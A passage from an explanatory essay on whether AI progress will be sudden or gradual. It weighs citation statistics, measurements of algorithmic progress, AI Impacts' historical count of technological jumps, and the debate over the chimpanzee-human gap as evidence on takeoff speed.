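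### One curve, two descriptions

If citations follow a lognormal distribution, the share held by the most-cited papers has an exact formula. The natural logarithm of citations then follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let z be the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top fraction p of this curve, and let Φ(x) be the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. The top fraction p of papers holds a share Φ(σ − z) of all citations, because counting each paper once for every citation shifts the bell curve up by σ standard deviations without changing its width.

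With σ² at 1.3, σ is 1.14. For the top 1 percent of papers, z is 2.33, so σ − z is −1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is about 0.12. The top 1 percent therefore hold about 12 percent of the citations. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

| Most-cited papers | z | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 2.33 | 12 percent |
| Top 10 percent | 1.28 | 44 percent |
| Top 20 percent | 0.84 | 62 percent |
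| Top 50 percent | 0 | 87 percent |

In a field of 10,000 papers, the most-cited one typically has about 40 times the average number of citations, or 0.4 percent of the total. In the 2008 study's microbiology sample, for example, the top article had 803 citations, about 0.4 percent of the total for 9,761 articles averaging 21.5 citations each.

A tenth of the papers get nearly half the citations, but no single paper gets even half of one percent, so people can argue either way about whether the distribution is lumpy. Issa Rice, on the wiki page *Lumpiness*, could not see why Hanson said that citations were not lumpy, or how uneven a distribution has to be to count as lumpy. Hanson's claim was mostly that AI is no lumpier than other fields, which can be true whichever word people use. But in the interview he also said outright that citations are "not that lumpy", and whether that is right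 depends on the question being asked. If a takeoff needs one team to make one discovery that outweighs everybody else's work, the relevant figure is 0.4 percent, which is reassuring. If one team could make most of a year's hundred best discoveries, the relevant figure is nearer 12 percent.

Both figures also depend on the assumption that a paper with twice the citations is an innovation twice as large. If the value of an innovation instead grows with the square of its citations, σ doubles, the top 1 percent of papers hold about 48 percent of the value, and the best of 10,000 holds about 4 percent. Both assumptions are consistent with the same citation counts, so the counts can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth.

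### Whether the test could have failed

Citations record what researchers pay attention to. The *Science* article that Hanson quoted explains the common curve with a model in which papers that already have many citations are more likely to get new ones, older papers lose their appeal, and each paper has its own attractiveness. The first two are citing habits that could produce similar curves even in fields whose discoveries differ greatly in size. A reader of Overcoming Bias made a related suggestion, that the curves are similar because nearly all citations come from the same kind of institution, academia.

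Hanson acknowledged part of this problem in a note added to his post on 24 March. He wrote that a believer in lumpy fields could suppose that citations follow an advance's rank within its field and not its size. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the second or a thousand times better. He thought this would be surprising and wanted to see clear evidence for it. But one would expect a uniform curve both if citations follow rank and if all fields really are equally lumpy, so the curve is not evidence for one over the other. Three days later, he suggested that data on patent values might be more directly relevant.

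The reader who mentioned academia also doubted that citations capture work at companies and in the military, where the most important results may be trade secrets. Hanson replied that people were mainly excited about published machine learning results, so there were enough of them to test. That was a fair answer in 2018 to people whose evidence was AlphaGo Zero. But it doesn't cover innovations that a company keeps secret, which are the most likely to put a single team ahead.

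Another reader objected that AI can improve itself, so there could be "some small lump that snowballs into the largest lump ever". Hanson answered that advances that allow more self-improvement are larger lumps. This makes the size of an innovation depend on everything that follows from it. The definition is reasonable, but it means nobody can judge the size of a recent innovation from its early citations, and the test was supposed to work on recent papers.

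Rice pointed out that a missing gear does not require lumpy innovation. Many small insights might make no visible difference until their number crosses a threshold, so an AI could suddenly become much better without any large insight. A reader of Hanson's post had given the example of the atomic bomb, where individual improvements added nothing to the yield until together they produced 22 kilotons.

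Hanson listed nuclear weapons among the large innovations, so a good test of lumpiness should have flagged nuclear physics in 1939, just after the discovery of fission. In the 2008 study, nuclear physics has a σ² of 1.4 in each of the three years sampled (1990, 1999 and 2004), close to the value for all fields together. Those years are long after the period that matters, so they do not prove that the test would have missed the bomb. But if every field yields the same citation curve, a field about to produce a bomb would have yielded it too. To show that his indicator works, Hanson needed at least one field that was widely agreed to be lumpy and whose citations departed from that curve at the time, and he did not offer one. He came close to conceding the point in the interview, where he said that lumpiness might be expected to vary by field, and "maybe it does in some more fundamental sense",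 but that the variation disappears when it is translated into citations.

### Machine learning's citations since 2018

Two studies from 2026 come close to running Hanson's test. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unequally citations were distributed using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper gets them all. The coefficient was flat until 2017, then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly, though the citation data are limited before 2012.

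A lognormal distribution with a σ² of 1.3 has a Gini coefficient of 0.58, so computer science before 2017 looked much like the fields in the 2008 study. A coefficient of 0.69 would correspond to a σ² of about 2.1, higher than in any of those 14 fields, and would raise the top 1 percent of papers' share of citations from about 13 percent to 19. The conversion is rough because Lu and colleagues measured the citations made in each year, not the citations that papers from a single year later received. Taken at face value, the rise in the coefficient shows that Hanson was right about the data available when he wrote, and that computer science has since come to differ moderately from other fields.

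The rise does not prove that innovations became larger, because citations can concentrate either when one paper is a far larger advance than the others or when more people work on the same thing. The same study found that over half of the researchers who changed subfield moved into AI, and that the vocabulary of abstracts narrowed along with the citations. Lu and colleagues interpret these trends as a field crowding around its latest success.

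The other study, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They fitted a curve in which citations fall as a power of a paper's rank. Machine learning had the steepest curve, with an exponent averaging about 1.2, and research on the web and information retrieval had the flattest, at about 0.9. This is the direction of difference we would expect if progress in machine learning were lumpy. The most-cited machine learning paper in the sample, which introduced the Transformer, had 21,210 citations, a little over twice as many as the second. Studies of the Transformer's effect on performance find a much larger step than this citation gap suggests.

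### Large and small steps in AI's algorithms

Hanson's other evidence on innovation is more closely tied to performance than citation counts are. In the interview, he recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He also argued that big ideas need many small complementary ones before they work, which smooths progress even when an insight is large. He thought most of the value of tools, in industry and in education, lies in the many specific ones. If intelligence is a collection of such tools, it will improve through many small gains. He acknowledged that intelligence might have a simple core that researchers had not yet reached, but saw no good reason to believe it.

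He gave these findings from memory and without figures, so they show how an informed economist understood the literature but cannot be checked as they stand. More exact measurements have since become available for AI. Researchers define *algorithmic progress* as a fall in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given standard, so an innovation's size is the factor by which it reduces that computation.

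Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured such factors for language models. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and recorded how much more computation the model then needed. Most components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings, so the gains partly overlapped.

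Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks most language researchers used before 2017. The saving in computation grew with the size of the training run, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. By extending the curves, they estimated savings of 77-fold at the scale of training in 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing a budget between a larger model and more text, contributed a further factor of 3.7. The total improvement over an LSTM came to about 3,360-fold. Because savings multiply, their shares have to be compared as logarithms. On this estimate, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 percent (log 352 / log 3,360) of the measured progress from 2012 to 2023.

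That is an enormous lump by the standards of the citation curve, but the estimate is weakly supported. None of the test models had more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the 2023 figure extends the trend far beyond that size. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho described this as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", though he still thought scale-dependent algorithms and better data were both important. The comparison also treats everything between a plain LSTM and a Transformer as one step. Researchers had been adding attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, to older networks since 2014, so some of the 352-fold gain came from that earlier work.

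Studies that begin after the Transformer find much smaller steps. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better text had cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 and better model design by 3.7, or 1.5-fold and 1.2-fold a year. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued from experience that much of what people credit to algorithms comes from cleaning and choosing data. If so, a large part of recent progress looks like that of the locomotives. However, Patel and Han's models were small, and they noted that their experiments would miss design changes that mainly help by making very large training runs possible.

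The most detailed record of individual steps comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain that averages less than 5 percent per record. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a newly released software library, accounted for a factor of about 21, and deep ideas and breakthroughs accounted for the remaining factor of roughly 1.5.

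The contest's most influential idea was a training method called Muon, which developers of much larger models later adopted. According to the list of early records in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Muon cut the record time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and a later bundle of four adjustments cut it by more, from 22.3 to 15.2. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the newest improvements had not appeared outside the contest's own code as of late 2025. A citation count would therefore miss them.

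The speedrun is a poor place to look for another innovation as large as the Transformer, because contestants start with a Transformer and must keep the model small. Gundlach, who analysed the same contest in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, found no improvement whose benefit clearly grew with scale, as the Transformer's had. He took the modest size of most records as support for his view that a few great algorithms drive the larger gains. A gradualist could argue that the same records add up to 31-fold progress without a great algorithm among them.

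Together, these studies suggest one very large step, or a few, followed by long runs of small ones. This pattern fits Hanson's view that innovation consists of a few big things matched with many small ones. But if the largest step's share is even roughly 72 percent, the progress of language models has been far lumpier than his citation curve would suggest.

But his conclusion was about one team getting far ahead, and a large innovation puts a team far ahead only if the team keeps it to itself. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and Google's competitors built on it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for lasting private advantages in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They use "secret sauce" to mean techniques that belong to one company, not Christiano's single key insight.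 They found such advantages among smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times more out of the same computation than others. At the frontier, though, 80 to 90 percent of performance came from the amount of computation, which had grown about 5,000-fold for the best models. Techniques shared by the whole industry had improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5.

The method cannot identify a sudden private discovery, which is the possibility that matters most to Yudkowsky's side. Mertens and colleagues gave each company one fixed advantage for the whole period, so the effect of such a discovery would end up among the unexplained differences between models. Even after allowing for the company and the date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. Most of that variation probably comes from tuning and specialisation. No team had turned a private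 discovery into a runaway lead by March 2025, but the unexplained variation is large enough that a private discovery could have gone undetected.

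## A count of sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts tried to measure the technologies themselves instead of counting citations. It collected historical records of ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and other technologies, and looked for sudden jumps ahead of the trend. The work ran from about 2015 to 2020, and its main authors were Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Kokotajlo. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reported 88 jumps, up from "about five" in early 2018.

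### How the researchers found their trends

AI Impacts began by asking for examples on Facebook and Quora, searching for images of abrupt graphs, and offering bounties of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples, as the science magazine Discover reported. It received around ninety suggestions. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the next step, choosing what to measure, with an invented case. If somebody said that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, the researchers might look for figures on the strength of hooks, their yearly cost and the number of fish one hook could catch. The measure they used depended largely on what data they could find.

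They left out measures that somebody could construct just to contain a jump. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. The final collection covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. (Grace gives 37 trends at the start of the report and 38 at the end.)

### Turning a leap into years

AI Impacts measured a jump by calculating how many years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, then subtracting the years since the last record. In its example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. If progress stops for a century and then returns to the earlier trend in one step, the jump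 is zero.

AI Impacts treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases. The choice can greatly change how many years of progress a jump represents. Suppose a measure doubles every ten years and then jumps from 100 to 800. On an exponential trend, the jump is three doublings, or 30 years of progress. On a straight line that continues the slope just before the jump, which is 100 × ln 2 / 10, or about 6.9 units a year, the 700-unit jump represents 101 years. AI Impacts instead used the average slope since the start of the trend, which is shallower in this case. If the record began 50 years earlier, at about 3, the average slope is 1.9 units a year and the jump represents about 360 years.

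The jumps that AI Impacts counted depend partly on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But the naval ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Of the 88 jumps AI Impacts counted, 19 were within the Royal Navy's own ships, and all 19 disappear when measured against the hyperbola.

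Computer chess had a jump that is too small for the count by either of two estimates. AI Impacts once put it at slightly over five years and dated it to 2007. This seems to be the same jump that its page *Historic trends in chess AI* puts at four years and dates to 2008. That page assumes that Elo, a rating calculated from the results of games, rises in a straight line. Part of the gain came from a better program, Rybka 3, and part came from faster hardware, because the Swedish association that keeps the ratings moved some programs to a faster computer at about the same time.

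### The ten events that passed the strictest test

Many of the 88 jumps departed from trends so short or noisy that no next value would have been very surprising. A researcher therefore judged each jump and called it *robust* if it broke clearly from an established trend. Twenty jumps were robust, and 14 of those were also large. Some events caused jumps in several trends at once, so the 14 come from ten events. The sizes below are from AI Impacts.

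| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
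| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

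Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years of progress. Grace expected more careful work to change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

Few of the ten look like the arrival of a missing piece. Brunel seems to have built the *Great Eastern* because he thought it was a good idea. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, fired a small payload and could hit only city-sized targets. Grace suspected that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had found it worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians.

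The missile illustrates another way to get a jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Before that, the fastest way to carry a weapon across was an aeroplane flying at 288 knots. Even if rockets had improved only a little each year, the first one with enough range would have broken the record by a huge margin. Grace pointed out that anyone watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted this. The transatlantic flight of 1919 follows the same pattern, with range as the threshold.

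The superconductor comes closest to Christiano's secret sauce. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found that a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material, could superconduct at around that temperature. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year. The record's growth rate went from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7. Both sides can use this case. A slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano's basic argument predicts, and it was only modestly ahead of the trend. But it came just one year before the big jump, and he defines a slow takeoff as requiring at least four.

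### What a year of progress is worth

Expressing jumps in years lets the researchers compare bridges with explosives, but it exaggerates small gains in fields that have stagnated. In 1569, Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest standing building by about two metres, which AI Impacts records as a jump of more than 100 years. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest standing structure, because the height of standing structures had recently started to rise quickly.

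Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate hides big gains in fast-moving fields. After the invention of the laser in 1960, the brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every six months for more than 15 years. A moderate jump meant ten years of progress, or 20 doublings at that rate, so a new laser would have had to be about a million times as bright as expected to count as one. This weakens the finding that the two AI trends in the collection, chess and image recognition, contained no jumps. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was itself only two years long. In a later forum argument about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, one participant noted that a jump of nearly four years on the trend in AI computing would probably not register at all under AI Impacts' method. The takeoff debate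 is about whether people would get years of warning or months, so four years of progress arriving at once would matter a great deal to it.

### First appearances

AI Impacts required at least two earlier data points before it would call anything a jump and, as with the scooters, excluded cases where a measure goes from zero to something. The rule is sensible, but it excludes many missing-piece cases, because a device that does nothing until its last part goes in has no earlier trend. For example, the airspeed records in the collection begin in 1903, so the first powered flight starts the trend and cannot be a jump in it. The only jump of more than ten years that AI Impacts found in that series is from 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the record.

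The count includes a new kind of device only if it can be compared with earlier technology on an older measure. The first telegraph cable under the Atlantic qualified because ships had been carrying messages across for centuries. The final list gives some support to AI Impacts' 2018 reply that important new abilities also show up as jumps in older measures. The first cable, the 1919 flight, the nuclear weapons and the missile were all new ways of doing something people had long done by other means. But they also suggest that when a new kind of technology overtakes an old one, it may do so by a wide margin, which is what Yudkowsky's side expects of AGI. Grace listed as an open question how often a "new kind of thing" causes jumps.

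AI Impacts' rule excludes jumps at the beginning of a technology, but the file published in *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) has a separate column for them. It lists the Wright brothers as a big jump in aviation. Nuño Sempere, who had already studied ship sizes and voyages around the world in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* in response to AI Impacts' call, based this entry on his judgement of the history and did not measure a trend.

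### Where the jumps were

AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely each measured the technology's purpose. A *feature* is good to have but not the main point, such as a ship's size. *Performance* is roughly the point of the activity, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Of which over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 32 |
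| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Product features account for 83 percent of the jumps, and the six measures of product performance contain no large jumps. Three other trends approximated a technology's overall value after costs, and they had no jumps either. This is good evidence for the gradualists' view that progress is smoother in the things people are trying hardest to improve. But the value measures were the hardest to reconstruct, so jumps in them could have gone unnoticed. Grace also suggested that people may be better at spotting jumps in product features, in which case the suggestions they sent in about features would have been right more often.

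The economic record of the ten events supports the same conclusion. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years, and the first Atlantic cable worked for only about a month. Some famous inventions barely changed existing trends. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in syphilis deaths, which were already falling. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are too noisy to be sure.

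Sudden jumps can still be dangerous. Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles changed what one country could do to another, and a sudden shift of power is much of what people fear about a fast takeoff. None of the 38 trends measures the output of a whole economy, the quantity in Christiano's definition, so the collection cannot directly show whether jumps in technology produce jumps in growth.

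### Korzekwa's patterns and the argument over measures

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) gave the examples behind AI Impacts' view that first versions of technologies have little practical value but improve quickly. Korzekwa also observed that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one, and that experts disagree about what will work right up until something does. Korzekwa thought there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of these four patterns was mostly wrong.

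Korzekwa's examples of weak first versions include the first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic, which was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser, whose spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa suggests that inventors racing to a milestone improve the one quality needed to reach it at the expense of others. The first nuclear weapon is Korzekwa's clearest exception.

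The evidence for speeding up is mixed but substantial. The average speed of an Atlantic crossing took about 300 years to double under sail and about 50 under steam, and then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. Progress in computer hardware, by contrast, stayed smooth through several changes of technology. Grace had already noticed that 15 of the 38 trends in the full collection had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with one of the jumps. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow.

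Korzekwa cautiously suggested that if AI follows these patterns, major new methods will first appear in systems that are generally poor, and rapid improvement will follow. But under the right conditions, such as a multi-billion-dollar effort by a state, the first version might already be powerful enough to pose a global risk.

In the comments, one reader objected that the sample came from a search for jumps, so it left out technologies such as computers and guns that had developed without any. The reader also suggested that AI might be more like big ships than lasers, with progress coming from building existing things on a larger scale. Korzekwa thought the objection about the sample was basically right, and accepted that there might be no clear "first version" of a world-changing AI.

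Another reader rejected the whole approach, arguing that one can find any pattern by choosing the technology, the period and the measure. Early nuclear weapons look unremarkable in explosive power per dollar, while the first Atlantic cable cut signal delay more than ten-million-fold as soon as it began operating. The reader thought physics would have been a better guide to the bomb than any trend in explosives, and expected that if humanity survived a sudden takeoff, some economics blogger would later draw a curve showing that each step had been modest. Korzekwa replied that the patterns described only what usually happens, and that one can see why nuclear weapons were different.

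AI Impacts measured the transatlantic telegraph cable by the average speed of a 140-character message, which rose about 32-fold. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Depending on the message, the cable was therefore an improvement of ten million times, 32 times or none. AI Impacts' choice of a short message is reasonable, since people do send them, but the size of the jump depends mostly on that choice.

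The commenters also disagreed about where a technology begins. The second reader pointed out that the steam engine might date from Thomas Newcomen's pump or from devices built in antiquity, and that the choice shifts every later calculation by more than a thousand years. A third reader thought the steam engine's history supported Korzekwa, because Newcomen's predecessors had built nearly useless devices and even his engine was practical only for pumping water out of coal mines.

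### What base rate the count can support

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, and this collection yields several. At least one large robust jump appeared in 32 percent of the trends, but the trends vary greatly in length, and some span thousands of years. The average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump per year, or about 2 percent over 20 years. Large robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in a trend.

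The last figure is the most relevant to AGI, because a forecaster wants to know whether a particular level of ability will arrive during a jump, and that depends on how much of the total progress happens in jumps. The yearly figure is useful for estimating whether one measure will jump in a given period. Both 0.1 percent and 14 percent can be correct readings of the data.

AI Impacts describes its collection as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends, because the researchers went looking for jumps. But their count could also be too low, since they studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

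In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere reviewed a broader sample of 50 technologies, from ceramics to cycling, and judged that between 4 and 12 of them (8 to 24 percent) had big jumps. A member of AI Impacts replied that eight of these subjects were also on AI Impacts' own list. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly having big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. Applying that confirmation rate would reduce Sempere's upper figure of 12 technologies to about five, or 10 percent, though a correction based on seven cases is crude. The member also argued that a subject as broad as robotics contains many technologies, most of which may never have jumped, so the rate for a single technology should be substantially lower.

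On a fair reading, perhaps a few percent, and at most about 14 percent, of progress on a typical measure comes in jumps that put it a century ahead of trend. This share is not the probability of a fast takeoff, because Christiano's test concerns how quickly the economy doubles, and growth could rise from 3 percent to 100 percent within two years without any single invention being a century ahead of its trend. His one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff is therefore compatible with a much lower base rate for jumps.

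Gradualists made the most use of the low numbers. In 2018, AI Impacts referred to an "extremely low base rate". The finished count made that phrase harder to defend, and Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, though still not that common. She explained that she had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, and that the more systematic method later found jumps nobody would notice by eye.

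One reader who returned to the report about two years later was surprised by how many jumps it contained, having remembered its message as "discontinuities barely happen at all, maybe nukes". The same reader doubted that more research on past trends would much improve forecasts of AI.

Proponents of discontinuity could also use the collection. One forum commenter argued that even hand-picked examples set a minimum rate of surprise when the pool of technologies is small. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both took nearly everyone by surprise, the chance that the next one will do so is at least 2 percent. Another commenter cited Grace's finding about growth rates to argue that AlphaGo and GPT-3, which both came earlier than expected, were a reason to expect more fast progress. Yudkowsky's case did not depend on such counts, because a collection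 of ship sizes and bridge spans does not cover his example of humans and chimpanzees.

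## Human evolution and the gap between chimpanzees and people

*The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* dates the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to about 7 million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same basic layout, although the human brain is about three times as large. Yet only humans have nuclear power plants and spacecraft. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a response to Christiano's 2018 essay, describes this contrast as the usual evidence for a discontinuous takeoff.

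According to one argument, natural selection turned apes into humans capable of science in only a few million years, so some small addition to a mind's design must be able to produce many abilities at once. AI developers might then make a similar addition without expecting it to have much effect.

The addition that separated humans from chimpanzees might have been a brain three times as large, plus a little fine-tuning. Developers can quickly triple the computing power behind an AI system, so this would suggest a very abrupt takeoff. The addition might instead have been a better learning algorithm that made extra brain tissue far more valuable than before.

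Christiano considered the chimpanzee comparison the best argument against his view. He wrote that if the system just short of AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would not be very useful, and a fast takeoff would probably follow.

### Christiano's answer and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano accepted that the jump happened but thought it was weak evidence about AI, because natural selection had not been favouring the abilities that jumped. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or building up culture, so he argued that it would be unsurprising if some simple change made chimpanzees much better at these things. Selection also acts on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing knowledge to the next generation, even though human intelligence is enormously valuable to groups. Individual fitness could therefore rise smoothly while the power of the species jumped.

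Christiano argued that technology behaves the same way, since features that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. The AI Impacts collection fits this argument because most of its jumps were in product features and very few in product performance. He expected AI's usefulness to rise steadily, since developers will be trying to improve it.

He also limited how much the example can prove. Let p be the probability that his explanation is right, judged before looking at chimpanzees. Even if intelligence has no inherent tendency to jump, the probability of a gap between chimpanzees and people is at least p. Observing the gap can therefore multiply the odds of such a tendency by at most 1/p. Someone who sets p at one half and starts with a 25 percent belief in the tendency should end up at 40 percent at most.

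One reader offered a version of the argument without chimpanzees. Most people's brains are about as large as the mathematician John von Neumann's was, but most people are much worse at inventing technology. Christiano thought his answer still applied, but less strongly because selection on humans comes closer to favouring technological aptitude.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the subject in 2021, Yudkowsky granted that generality might develop differently if designers aimed for it. GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without knowing their rules in advance, already had wide but shallow generality. He called the rest of Christiano's answer an argument from ignorance because it showed that AI developers' circumstances differ from evolution's, then assumed that the different result would be smooth.

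Yudkowsky argued that natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. He reasoned that since people became capable in a huge number of fields at once, there must be a way to produce that breadth of ability by adding a few genes to something like a chimpanzee. He wrote that in some parts of the space of possible designs, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". Selection had shaped the human brain for chipping flint and outwitting rivals, but the same brain let people build nuclear plants once they had accumulated the knowledge.

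This argument doesn't depend on what selection favoured, so Christiano's answer does not refute it. But it shows only that such a design exists. A takeoff is fast if developers reach the design before weaker AI has transformed the economy. Evolution is poor evidence about which will happen first, because there was no market for animals with partly general intelligence.

### Would a simple change improve a chimpanzee?

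Ngo thought it disappointing that Christiano's influential answer had received so little engagement. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), he split it into two questions:

1. Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture?
2. Will people continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems?

Ngo thought Christiano's answer required a yes to both questions, and he put the probability of a yes at 50 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second. He focused on culture because so much intellectual work builds on what other people know.

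In Ngo's view chimpanzees have good memories and social skills but seriously lack language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can pronounce words, have nothing like a language. He considered three explanations:

- Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to animals whose other abilities are below human level (40 percent).
- The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them (45 percent).
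- The skills are too complex for such animals to evolve (15 percent).

Only the second explanation fits Christiano's answer well. If either of the others is right, AI might also improve abruptly, because an important skill would become useful or learnable only once other skills were in place.

Ngo supported the first explanation mainly with research by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy one another. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability f, the first failure comes, on average, at attempt 1/(1 − f). That is the tenth attempt at 90 percent accuracy, the twentieth at 95 percent and the hundredth at 99 percent. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore sharply increase how much a group retains. A reader objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house, so the number of skills a group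 can keep might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive.

Ngo was torn about the second explanation. It is hard for selection on individuals to favour language, because language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and the listener may be deceived or give nothing in return. However, many altruistic behaviours have overcome the same obstacles by starting among relatives. If proto-culture was even more useful, it is odd that it did not start that way too. Ngo still found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

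On the second question, Ngo doubted that AI researchers would do much better than evolution. The field had dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also suspected that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. In machine learning, an automatic training process does most of the detailed design, so researchers understand their products less well than other engineers do. Developers may also be unable to specify what they want, and might instead train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope that wider skills follow, as happened with GPT-3. In that case, their wish for a useful AI would do little to prevent surprises.

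One reader multiplied the two probabilities and found that Christiano's argument has about a 15 percent chance of holding if it needs both answers to be yes. Yet Ngo reported only a small shift towards a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that each time he narrowed the question, he became less confident that it still captured the original dispute.

Shah thought the first question was the wrong one to ask, since simple changes to chimpanzees obviously exist, or humans could not have evolved. He focused instead on what a selection process rewards. In his view, evolution had not been selecting for culture, whereas Ngo had written as if evolution had overlooked it. Shah questioned whether a monkey with a little proto-culture would really have more children. As an analogy, he imagined studying physics for years and then quickly learning abstract algebra once he needed it for relativity. A graph of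 his algebra skill would show a sudden jump, but nobody would call the years of physics an oversight. Shah expected gradual progress even if people were as bad at designing minds as evolution, as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

Ngo then explained that by "simple" he meant a change that moderate selection for proto-culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years. He proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to progress much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

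Shah's distinction is right about evolution. It does not settle how closely AI training follows usefulness, which was Ngo's better point. Developers can discard a model that is not useful, but they can only choose among the models their training methods produce.

### More neurons or better algorithms

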